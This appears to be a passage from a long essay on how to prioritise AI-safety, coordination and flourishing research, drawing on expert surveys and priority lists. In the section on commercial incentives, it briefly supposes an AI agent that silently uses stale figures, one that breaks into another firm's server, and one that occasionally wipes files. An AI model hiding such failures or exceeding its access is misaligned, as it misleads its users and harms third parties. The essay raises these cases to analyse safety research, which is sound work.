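Only a group of eight is stable. If there are nine or ten members, any one of them can leave and still get the warnings. Seven or fewer members would pay without getting any warnings.

A more capable AI system wouldn't help these hospitals, because the one they have already works. Their problem is that joining pays off for a hospital only if exactly seven others join, so it should join only if it thinks the chance of that is above 60% (3 ÷ 5). Research could improve the situation in several ways:

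- *Assurance.* Somebody could design an agreement under which no hospital pays until eight have signed. A hospital that signs no longer risks paying for nothing, though it might still hold out in the hope of getting the warnings free.
- *Standards.* A common format for patient records might let the system work with data from five hospitals. Only five would then have to pay, and the total gain would be 35.
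- *Lower costs.* If joining cost 1 instead of 3, the chance a hospital needs would fall from 60% to 20%, and the total gain with eight members would rise to 42. But a hospital that joined alone would still lose 1, so nobody joining would remain stable.

A company that sells the system could itself offer the agreement, since it would then make eight sales instead of none. So a threshold alone doesn't prove that anyone outside the market has to intervene. Outside research is more likely to be needed when no company could charge for the solution, as with a shared record format or a treaty between governments.

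### AI that helps people decide and agree

Commenting on Critch's post, Christiano wrote that making AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society was one of the most important kinds of research other than alignment. He also suggested that aligned AI could help people negotiate or draft agreements. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) give a much longer list of useful tasks and argue that researchers can bring tools for many of them into use sooner.

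Some of the tools would help people predict future events. An AI forecaster with a public record of accurate forecasts might convince two rival governments that they face the same danger, even if neither would believe the other's analysts. AI systems could also check facts, or help people think through moral questions before they make a terrible mistake.

Other tools would help people reach agreements and keep them. Suppose two AI companies would each delay a new model if the other did the same. One would accept a delay of up to six months and the other up to four, but neither wants to reveal this to a competitor. An AI mediator could hear both figures in confidence and propose four months. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think such tools could also help when there are many parties or little time, two common reasons negotiators miss deals that everyone would have liked.

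Verification matters when all sides would accept a deal if they could trust one another to follow it. A human inspector at a rival's data centre may remember what she saw, but an AI inspector could read the same records, report only whether the company had kept to the agreement, and keep no copy. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest similar monitoring to check that nobody is building very destructive weapons, without the loss of privacy that surveillance usually involves.

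Their last group of tools deals with particular dangers. AI could do some alignment research, make powerful models harder to steal, or screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from using them to build a new pandemic virus.

They concede that companies will eventually develop most valuable applications anyway. Researchers might bring the most obviously profitable ones forward by only weeks or months, but others by many months or even years. Even a small speed-up can matter if it changes the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose that AI able to design a dangerous virus will arrive in June, and software able to recognise such viruses in September. Bringing the software forward by four months would make it available in May, a month before the AI.

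Much of the work needed is fairly ordinary. To build an AI adviser that catches bad decisions, researchers could collect a large set of past decisions with the mistakes marked. To improve AI negotiators, they could write a test that measures the quality of the agreements they reach, which developers could use in training. Researchers can also write software that lets an existing model use tools and work through a task in stages. Sometimes the model is already good enough, and people need a better interface or a provider they trust.

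Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend that around 30% of the people working on existential risk focus on this work now, and they think more than half could reasonably do so once the applications become very important. They expect the work to direct much more AI labour than ordinary technical research does. They also think it is easier to contribute to than politics, where many people compete for influence over a few important decisions.

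The 30% is a judgment based on how fast AI is improving and the advantages of entering a field early. Cotton-Barratt's formula implies logarithmic returns, under which 30% would be the right share if these tools accounted for about 30% of the value that the whole field could produce. The figure also includes people who automate alignment research, so somebody who puts alignment first could accept it and assign everyone in that 30% to alignment.

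More seriously, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue from what the tools could do, and don't report a trial in which an AI mediator helped people reach a better agreement. In a convincing trial, researchers would randomly assign groups with a real dispute, such as neighbours who share a water supply, to an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. They would then have to check some months later whether the groups had kept their agreements, since people may like a well-written compromise at first but ignore it when water is scarce.

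### Which capabilities to bring forward

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, propose a general rule for deciding which technologies to advance. Some technologies make others less dangerous or replace them with something safer, as wind turbines replace coal plants. The researchers argue that governments and funders should therefore influence the relative timing of when technologies arrive. Bostrom had described the idea in *Superintelligence*, as the same researchers acknowledge in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, but it had mostly circulated within a small community.

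The rule compares arrival dates, so it can favour a technology that also has bad uses. To apply it, a funder has to predict what each technology will do and be able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think that both are sometimes possible and that the rule can still help when a harmful technology is already widespread. In the virus example, the screening software would still be useful if it arrived late, though some people might have died by then.

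People can follow the rule by advancing the safer technology or by holding back the dangerous one. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer the first. One team can build a helpful tool without permission, but a team that gives up a dangerous one achieves little if a competitor builds it instead. Delaying technology also harms the people who want it, which provokes opposition. But anyone can build a harmful tool without permission too, so a strategy of only speeding up safer technology could turn into a race that defenders have to keep winning.

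Funders could also try to change how developers build AI in general. For example, an agent that plans in readable text is easier to check than one trained end to end to produce results. If more developers built agents that plan this way, later systems might follow the same design. The effects could outlast those of a single tool, but competing with the largest companies' preferred designs could be very expensive, and success might speed up AI development as a whole.

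The rule considers only risk, which leaves a large gap in a ranking that also counts beneficial use. A system that discovered cancer drugs would get no credit unless it also made some other technology safer. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's approach has the same gap. They note that AI could raise crop yields, which might make wars less likely and so might lower existential risk, but they guess that the most important applications are elsewhere. That may be right for existential risk, but the main benefit of better harvests is that people have enough to eat. A ranking that covers both risk and beneficial use needs to count this benefit separately.

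### AI designed to help people flourish

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems every month. They want alignment researchers to study how these systems could make people's lives better, as well as how to stop them from doing harm. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the proposal comes partly from within the industry.

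They use *negative alignment* to mean research on preventing harm, and *positive alignment* to mean developing AI that remains safe and cooperative while actively supporting "human and ecological flourishing". Flourishing includes health, close relationships, a sense of purpose and good character. What it requires varies between people and cultures.

Laukkonen and colleagues credit negative alignment with real progress. The first large language models refused almost no harmful requests, while current ones refuse more than 97%. But a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may still flatter its users, distract them or make them dependent on it. Developers usually deal with such faults one by one, sometimes after people have suffered from them.

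Laukkonen and colleagues picture an AI system's possible behaviour as a landscape. Training against harm puts barriers around the worst areas, but the system can still settle anywhere in a large middle area where its behaviour is neither unsafe nor very helpful to people. Positive alignment, the alternative, would add places that attract the system because its behaviour there helps people. Laukkonen and colleagues hope that a system drawn to these places would also avoid many faults that nobody had thought to forbid.

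Suppose a student asks a chatbot to write her history essay. The request is harmless, so a system that only avoids harm might write the essay. If she has told the system that she wants to write better, a positively aligned one might ask for her own first paragraph and help her improve it. Another student, who has chosen a system that simply follows instructions, would get the essay.

This choice is important to Laukkonen and colleagues because they worry about paternalism, since a company that decided what a good life looks like could quietly push a billion people toward it. They therefore want users and communities to decide what their systems should aim for, and they favour having many bodies oversee AI instead of one. This protects the student from the company's idea of a good life, but she may still make a worse choice herself by picking the flattering system because it is more pleasant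 to talk to.

Competition could make this worse. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose customers to companies that don't, even if most people would be better off if every company did. The companies' position would then be somewhat like the hospitals'. Research could help by measuring whether a chatbot's users are better off after six months, so that schools, employers and parents could compare products on more than how pleasant they are.

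The idea that aiming at flourishing also prevents harm still needs testing. Laukkonen and colleagues support it with an analogy to psychology, which concentrated on mental illness for most of the twentieth century before many psychologists began to study wellbeing as well. Some of the newer methods also reduced psychiatric symptoms. But training a language model may not work the same way as treating a patient. Researchers could test the idea by training one copy of a model to avoid a list of known faults and another to support users' long-term aims, then checking both for faults that weren't on the list.

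Laukkonen and colleagues don't want positive alignment to replace safety research, and they don't estimate how many researchers should move to it. Their definition of positive alignment also requires a system to be safe, so it may depend on the success of alignment in the narrow sense. Their proposal is strongest as a case for a second field alongside safety research.

Even a modest improvement in people's lives would be worth far more if lock-in made it last. But as the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* points out, someone can care about AI's largest opportunities without being a longtermist. Making a billion people's lives slightly better would be a large benefit even if the improvement lasted only 20 years.

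### Putting adoption and resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor give existential risk less weight than the other researchers in this section do. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, and both from *diffusion*, in which people and organisations learn to use the products well. Most of the benefits come with diffusion, which they expect to take decades.

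For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, factories gained little from electricity. They became much more productive only when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and trained workers differently. AI products can also fail in ways that tests don't reveal. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors had already noticed.

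A researcher who accepts this view might do more good by testing AI with nurses on a real ward than by improving the model. Governments could help by digitising records, training workers, or settling legal questions that make people reluctant to use a new technology. When American regulators set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. Governments can also adopt AI too eagerly, as New York City did when it released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

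Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey as evidence of slow diffusion. It found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. AI has improved so much since then that these figures are a poor guide to its use today. They still show why counting users can be misleading, since someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a month counts as much as a programmer who uses it all day.

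Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that more research could settle whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before further measurements resolved the question. They also argue that organisations won't trust an AI system with important decisions until it has handled less important ones well, so they wouldn't let a robot run a factory if it stole paperclips when told to hurry.

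This argument is about adoption by customers, but a dangerous system might not need customers to cause harm. Developers give AI agents tools and network access during training and testing, so an agent could do serious damage before anybody buys it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, which is slow. A misaligned AI system wouldn't have to wait either. The asteroid comparison also supports more research on misalignment, since astronomers dealt with their uncertainty by taking more measurements.

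The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing down defences against a technology that isn't normal would be especially dangerous.

Those conclusions centre on *resilience*, the ability to take a shock, limit the harm and keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor would improve the filters that catch fraudulent emails instead of trying to make a model that can't write them, because a model lacks the information to distinguish a persuasive marketing message from a fraudulent one. They would also protect hospitals and power grids against attacks and tighten checks on dangerous biological materials. Many of these defences would work against both human and AI attackers. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding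 AI as normal technology*, they add that resilience is important for risks more diffuse than a single catastrophe.

They think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, since there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model. So they don't reach these priorities by multiplying probabilities by values. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their own view of AI turned out to be wrong. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government all qualify.

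Open models, which anybody can download and modify, are a harder case. They give defenders access to powerful AI and keep a few companies from controlling it, but they could also make a superintelligent system impossible to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor would promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course. Somebody who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 30% would probably oppose promoting them, but could still support nearly everything else on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. The disagreement about existential risk therefore matters less for choosing research than their worldview suggests, except where wider access to AI would also make it harder to control.

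Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments do so little to build resilience because it requires legislators, agencies, hospitals, schools and electricity companies to act together, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies quickly. Many people also find restrictions satisfying because they place the burden on the companies that create the risk. Resilience, the policy Kapoor and Narayanan favour, therefore faces a coordination problem, and a tool that helped hundreds of local authorities agree on common defences would be useful even if AI is a normal technology.

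### Could the tools be redundant or harmful?

Companies will pay for AI that negotiates with their suppliers, so a charity that builds another such system may add little. If it releases a tool in January and a company would have released an equally good one in July, people get the tool six months earlier. That could matter a lot if two governments are negotiating in March, but otherwise very little. A charity's tool might also discourage a company from building its own. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge both problems and recommend applications with few paying customers. Treaty verification looks like a good candidate, since only a handful of governments would buy tools for it.

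The work could also become obsolete, as earlier translation software did after deep learning. A team may spend a year teaching a model to do something that a newer model can do without help. A carefully labelled set of past negotiations should remain useful for longer than software that compensates for the weaknesses of one model.

Misuse is harder to deal with, because a tool that helps people act together will help bad groups too. The hospitals in the invented example could instead be ten suppliers who want to fix prices and need eight to join for the scheme to work. An agreement that binds nobody until eight have signed would help them, and their customers would be worse off. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry that small groups could use such tools to seize power and keep it. They also worry about commitment tools. Somebody who can credibly commit to a threat can extort other people, and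 a generation that can make unbreakable agreements may bind its descendants to a foolish one.

These dangers should lower the value of some projects much more than others. A forecasting system that publishes its predictions gives a small group little advantage over everyone else, but a negotiation tool used privately to find the easiest coalition to assemble that can outvote the rest could give it a large one. Negotiation tools ought to score lower for this reason, just as agent foundations did in Critch's scoring.

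The tools might also speed up AI in general. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think automated negotiation would speed it up very little. It might attract investment to AI, but it would also draw talented people away from more central work. Automating alignment research is riskier, because a system that can do one kind of AI research can probably help with others. For a tool like that, they would weigh the benefit of having it early against the value of the preparations people could make if AI advanced more slowly.

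Tests for AI systems can have the same side effect. A developer who trains a model to score well on a forecasting test may also make it better at planning and research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend tests that improve the intended skill while affecting other skills as little as possible, though this may be difficult for forecasting because it draws on so many kinds of reasoning. Funders who are very worried about speeding up AI can choose work that doesn't involve changing the models. The hospitals, for example, needed a contract, a common record format or a lower price, none of which would have made the AI system more capable.

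## What published surveys and priority lists put first

Critch's scores and the 30% that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommended each reflect the judgment of only one or two people. Other groups have surveyed more people or keep a public list that they update. Their top priorities differ widely and include forecasts of what AI will be able to do, a national strategy against the theft of AI models, lobbying, and loss of control over AI systems. Much of this disagreement arises because the groups were ranking different kinds of things.

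### Fifty-three specialists on technical research

The most detailed ranking comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divides technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. The team invited 515 researchers to rate these areas, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

Few earlier sources ranked research areas. The 2022 Pragmatic AI Safety table rated research problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, but the ratings were its authors' own. Most overviews, including the 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus, listed topics without ranking them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) again synthesizes points on which researchers broadly agree, but agreement that a topic matters doesn't show whether it deserves more funding than another.

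In the survey, each respondent chose the broad fields that matched their expertise, then marked the areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

- *Importance*: solving the area's main problems, and putting the solutions to use, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm means over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- *Tractability*: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

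O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. For example, nine people rated the monitoring of AI agents. Their averages were 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, which gives a score of 19.7. The final ranking leaves out 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on one of the questions. The table shows some of the 76 that remain.

| Place | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
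|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting the abilities that emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Testing for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 7 | Measuring how groups of AI agents behave | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
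| 32 | Debate between AI systems, with a human judge | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| 44 | Access control for models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| 59 | Theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| 64 | Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 2.80 | 3.50 | 9.80 | 4–5 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training reduces a network's errors | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

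Forecasting came first, but only three people rated its importance, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its score would have dropped to 18.4 and it would have come sixth. The area that did come sixth, dangerous abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, has much firmer support because 16 people rated it and they agreed more closely than the raters of any other area.

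The threshold for severe harm is far below extinction, so a method that prevents a power cut costing $10 billion could score as high as one that prevents extinction. The scores also don't measure how much better one area is than another. The top area's score is about 4.6 times the bottom area's, but people only rated how strongly they agreed with a statement, from 1 to 5. Two people could both strongly agree that an area would significantly reduce the risk, even if one expects a reduction of a tenth and the other expects a reduction of half.

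O'Brien and colleagues' second question asked what an *extra* $10 million would achieve in each area, which depends on how much money the area has now. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the question combines tractability with neglectedness. The survey didn't ask how many people already work on each area, but a funder who divided the promise scores by that number would count crowding twice. This assumes that respondents knew roughly how much others were spending.

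The two-year limit also lowers the ranking of some areas. Access control, which limits who can get at a model and how, tied for third on importance but came 44th overall because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. For this kind of security work, O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting two to five years.

### Multi-agent work and alignment theory

All six areas on interactions among AI agents ranked in the top 18. They include security, collusion and how networks of agents can become unstable. This fits Critch's view that much of the danger lies in interactions, though he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 out of 10 for helpfulness.

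The survey offers less support for his remedy. It counted social choice theory as part of mechanism design, which came 64th. But managing conflicts between different values came 10th, and a project on how to combine a group's wishes could fit under either heading. Only four or five people rated each of these areas.

Accountability, which shared the top of Critch's list, isn't in the survey's ranking because too few people rated it, so the survey can't show whether specialists would have put it above or below alignment. Every area under fairness, ethics and privacy is missing for the same reason. One of the missing areas is research on preventing AI from concentrating power.

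The six areas on the theoretical foundations of alignment, which include decision theory and formal proofs that a system is safe, ranked low, between 45th and 72nd. The short time limit explains only part of this, since their importance scores were also middling, from 2.9 to 3.9. More practical proposals for supervising systems that are hard for people to check ranked from 32nd (debate) to 69th (training on feedback from other AI systems).

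Rankings within interpretability were even more spread out. Research on whether interpretability methods are reliable came 13th, while the analysis of individual features and circuits inside a network came 60th, with the second-widest disagreement of any area. A funder who supports "interpretability" based on Critch's rating of 8 could therefore be funding either kind of work.

People may overrate their own fields, and O'Brien and colleagues found their respondents mainly by inviting researchers whose papers they had used as examples of each area. The survey was anonymous, so they couldn't check for this bias. It makes the high scores for multi-agent work less convincing, because many of the people who gave them probably do that work. It makes the low scores for theory more convincing, since the ten to twelve people who gave them had chosen theory as an area of expertise. But they were far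 from unanimous, and research on AI designs that people can verify mathematically had the widest disagreement in the survey.

Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or better on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong signal for funders, but it is weaker evidence because respondents were rating their own field.

### Security projects and risks

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank security work by importance and by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance but isn't among the six most cost-effective projects. The experts ranked a public collection of security tools and guidance as the most cost-effective project, though it isn't among the ten most important.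 Presumably the collection would do much less good but cost very little. Systems for sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

Specifications for red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Three members of the team work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND, a research organisation involved in the project, had independent reviewers check for bias. The invited experts set the ranking, but Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and workshop that produced it.

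*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that ranked risks instead of research. In three rounds, 272 experts rated how severe 24 risks would be over the next five years. Between rounds, they could read one another's reasons and change their minds. Competitive dynamics, in which companies or states cut corners to win a race, tied for first place with AI that has dangerous capabilities. The other three risks in the top five were weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information.

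The high ranking of competitive dynamics helps the case for coordination research, but a severe risk isn't necessarily one that research can reduce. Saeri and colleagues also asked experts how pragmatic precautions would change the risks. With no new precautions, the experts saw a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With precautions, the chance fell to 10% or less. For dangerous capabilities, it started at 21.5% and stayed above 10%. So the experts seem to think that measures against racing would help, though those measures might need lawyers and diplomats more than researchers.

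The results are least useful on AI welfare, one of the concerns behind work on better futures. The severity scale had no category for harm to AI systems, and several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question.

### Advocacy before research

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and policy, so their respondents couldn't say that the next $10 million should go to something other than technical research. Michael Dickens, whom the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned to look for neglected projects, thinks a lot of that money should go elsewhere. Technical safety research already gets money from companies and from funders who look for neglected ideas. AI policy work gets less, and most of that goes to researching which policies would be good rather than advocating for them. Dickens cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that there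 are three governance researchers for every advocate.

Dickens named four top projects, in no particular order:

- talking to policymakers about extinction risk;
- drafting laws to reduce it, since a politician who would support a bill may not write one;
- persuading AI companies to train their models to take animals into account;
- finding ways to make the world after transformative AI better for animals.

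Rethink Priorities' summary describes a review of 34 areas and 77 organisations, but Dickens writes that he narrowed his review to two areas, advocacy and AI for animals. He chose advocacy largely because he already believed it was neglected, and he hadn't seriously tried to measure how much work goes into it compared with research. He also had three months and no policy background. His review is therefore more useful for choosing among advocacy projects than for deciding whether advocacy should come before alignment.

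He takes seriously the risk that advocacy will backfire, because people who talked about how important AI would be have encouraged others to build it. He wants advocates to stress the danger of misalignment instead. Even then, clumsy advocacy could leave the world worse off, while clumsy research more often just wastes money, which is a reason to be more selective about who does advocacy.

His argument for AI and animals relies on simple arithmetic. He supposes a 20% chance that AI aligned with human wishes would still be bad for animals. The area gets much less than 20% as much funding as AI safety, so he infers that the next dollar does more good there. The comparison holds if misalignment has a 50% chance of happening, the two outcomes are equally bad and the two problems are equally tractable. The chance of each bad outcome is then

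$$0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1 \quad \text{for animals}, \qquad 0.5 \quad \text{for misalignment},$$

a ratio of 20%. If misalignment has a 90% chance, the same calculation gives 0.02 against 0.9, or about 2%. Rethink Priorities' summary puts the area's share of AI safety resources at under 5%, so on these figures it might not be underfunded at all.

### The 80,000 Hours list

80,000 Hours ranks whole problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability to show where one more person would do the most good. When Small Wars Journal (2026) reposted the list in January, the first three entries were AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power among people, and engineered pandemics. A later menu on the 80,000 Hours website has the same top three, with the first renamed "loss of control", followed by great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. A separate group of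 "emerging priorities" includes the moral status of digital minds, gradual disempowerment (people slowly ceding control to AI), space governance and AI-enhanced decision making.

The list took roughly this shape in June 2025. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explains that 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top. Until then, its top-ranked entry on AI had focused mainly on misaligned AI. 80,000 Hours also removed improving institutional decision-making, which it considers a way of working on problems rather than a problem in itself. This change, made for clarity, took a large part of coordination research off the list, but the organisation says it still thinks such work is very important.

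The order is tentative. 80,000 Hours lists AI takeover first, but says in the same post that power grabs are so neglected that it might be even more important for people to consider working on them. It also says that power grabs could turn out to be a small additional problem if people dealt with the other problems.

The organisation acknowledges that its ranking depends heavily on its worldview. Factory farming and global health would move up if it didn't expect AI to be transformative soon and gave less weight to future generations, existential risks and highly uncertain projects. If it cared only about people alive today but still expected transformative AI by 2030, risks from AI and pandemics would plausibly stay at the top, because they threaten those people too.

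### Why the lists disagree

| List | What it ranks | Measure | Allows for crowding? | Counts benefits of AI? | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Technical areas | Importance × tractability | Partly | No | Forecasting new abilities |
| Gekker and colleagues | Security projects | Importance; cost-effectiveness | Partly, in the second ranking | No | Deterrence strategy; collection of security tools |
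| Saeri and colleagues | Risks | Severity over five years | No | No | Dangerous capabilities, tied with competitive dynamics |
| Dickens | Projects | Promise for reducing extinction risk or helping animals | Yes | Mainly for animals | Four projects, unordered |
| 80,000 Hours | Whole problems | Scale, neglectedness, solvability | Yes | Indirectly | Loss of control |

As in the debate-week vote, people can seem to disagree because they are answering different questions. Someone could, without contradiction, agree with 80,000 Hours that loss of control is the most pressing problem, with Dickens that advocacy is the most neglected way to work on it, and with most of O'Brien's respondents that testing for dangerous abilities is the best technical research.

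None of the lists is enough to determine how much beneficial use should change the order. Most measure only harm. The 80,000 Hours list includes some work with large benefits, such as AI tools for better decisions, but has no entry for using AI to cure diseases or improve public services. That such uses are missing from the lists is not evidence that they would do less good than the work listed.

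### How many people, and how much money

The best-known headcount comes from 80,000 Hours, which estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks from AI. Elsewhere it says that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing AI risks of any kind, and only a handful on power grabs. These are round numbers from a single organisation, but separate estimates also suggest that the fields outside alignment are tiny, with about ten people working on a near-best future and five to ten on aligning institutions and markets.

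Estimates of spending are even rougher. Rethink Priorities' summary of Dickens's review puts spending on getting safety measures adopted, including advocacy and communication, at less than 10% of spending on research. AI companies also pay for policy work, but Dickens thinks they mostly oppose safety rules, so counting all AI lobbying would make safety advocacy look far better funded than it is. For technical research, O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 call for proposals in which the foundation Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas. That is about $1.9 million per area on average, so the $10 million in their survey question would have been a very large grant for a single area.

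With 1,000 people in alignment and 30 in a small field, alignment would need to be about 33 times as good on scale and tractability combined to be the better choice for the next researcher. It could be, if the small field's problem is minor or hopeless. If 70 more people joined the small field, alignment would need to be only ten times as good.

### Choosing from a list

A list can go out of date because people follow it. 80,000 Hours writes that its list would have to be totally different if everyone took its advice. O'Brien and colleagues asked about one extra $10 million, so their results don't show what a second $10 million would do. The first few people in a new field also find out whether it is promising, which is useful to know even if it isn't. This gives a large group a reason to spread across areas instead of all working on the top entry.

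Personal fit can matter more than an area's rank. 80,000 Hours thinks a person may have 100 times as much impact in a role that suits them better, which would outweigh the factor of 33 above. The areas also require different skills. Alignment researchers can often agree on what would be useful without agreeing about ethics, while research on digital minds, or on what a good future would look like, depends much more on philosophical judgment and on deciding which questions matter. Somebody who is excited about one of these last two topics and has no stronger advantage in alignment should probably work on it, but a gifted machine learning engineer with no patience for philosophy probably shouldn't, even if the field has very few people.

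Rankings can also reverse depending on how soon transformative AI arrives. Suppose a new research field would produce 10 units of good after eight years, and a lobbying campaign would produce 6 units after two. If transformative AI arrives within five years, the field's results come too late, but the campaign still does good. The field is the better choice only if the chance of that is below 40%. Dickens puts the chance anywhere from 25% to 75%, so either option could rank first. He thinks most AI safety work suits a world with at least two decades left, and that people neglect work that would help sooner.

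He uses a similar argument to set aside digital minds, better futures and gradual disempowerment, although he considers them extremely important and more neglected than misalignment. Like MacAskill and Trammell, he worries that AI could make early human work on such problems unnecessary, and he thinks that if AI can't help, people have little hope of solving them in time. He is quite uncertain about this and admits that timelines could be long enough for people who start now but too short for those who wait.

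Early work could still be useful even if AI does most of the later research. For example, governments might be unable to agree on a new international body within a month, even with excellent AI advice, so someone would need to draft the proposal beforehand.

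## Will AI companies solve alignment without extra help?

Companies might make outside work on alignment unnecessary, just as AI might make early human work on institutions unnecessary. If companies use customers' money to pay for alignment research, an outside researcher who joins the field adds only what companies would have missed or found too late. That researcher may do more good in an area that no company pays for.

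Suppose an outside team could stop AI agents from exceeding their instructions, and that this would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point. If there is an 80% chance that a company would have found an equally good method in time, the team's work cuts the risk by 0.2 points. If the chance is 95%, it cuts the risk by 0.05 points, and a team working on treaty verification would be a better choice even if it cut the risk by 0.1 points.

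### What customers notice

A business that uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers won't renew the contract if the agent pays the wrong ones. Developers therefore have to learn what users want and build systems that do it reliably, which is why Critch expected companies to pay for research on preference learning and robustness. Alignment has also become a selling point. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a November 2026 product, GPT-6 Cyber, under a title about "aligned cybersecurity agents".

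This argument works for failures that customers notice and suffer from. It is weaker for rare ones. Imagine an agent that wipes a customer's files once in every million tasks. If the company runs 10,000 tests before release, the chance that any of them reveals the fault is

$$1 - (1 - 0.000001)^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

If customers then give the agent 10 million tasks a day, about ten customers will lose their files on the first day. They will complain, and the company will probably fix the fault. Commercial pressure can therefore get rare failures fixed if everyone survives the first few, but it comes too late if the first failure is catastrophic.

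Customers may also reward failures they can't see. An agent that can't open a database might complete a report with old figures without mentioning it. The customer could easily prefer this report to an unfinished one from a competing agent that disclosed the problem.

If the agent broke into another firm's server to get the figures, the owner would get an even better report, but the other firm would be harmed. Anthropic researchers found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. A buyer who could judge only effectiveness would therefore choose the team.

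Laws can make companies pay for the harm they cause others. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but doesn't expect it without regulation. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports his argument that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

### Shah's 10%

Shah estimated a 10% risk of existentially bad alignment failures, mainly because companies already have strong incentives to align their systems. He suggested that he and Critch might agree about these incentives and disagree mostly about governance.

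Shah's 10% estimate is conditional on longtermists doing nothing, so it doesn't show how much they could reduce the risk. If 1,000 researchers would cut the risk to 5%, each would avert 0.005 percentage points on average. If they would cut it only to 9%, each would avert an average of 0.001 points. Two people who accept Shah's estimate could therefore disagree by a factor of five about the value of the work.

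The condition is also hard to test, because longtermists have been intervening for years. A 2017 paper that Critch listed as a good example of preference learning trained systems on people's comparisons of two outputs. Its authors included Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, who all worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The method became a standard part of training chatbots. Companies have since paid for a great deal of preference learning, but people with longer-term worries helped invent it, and nobody can observe how well the companies would have managed without them.

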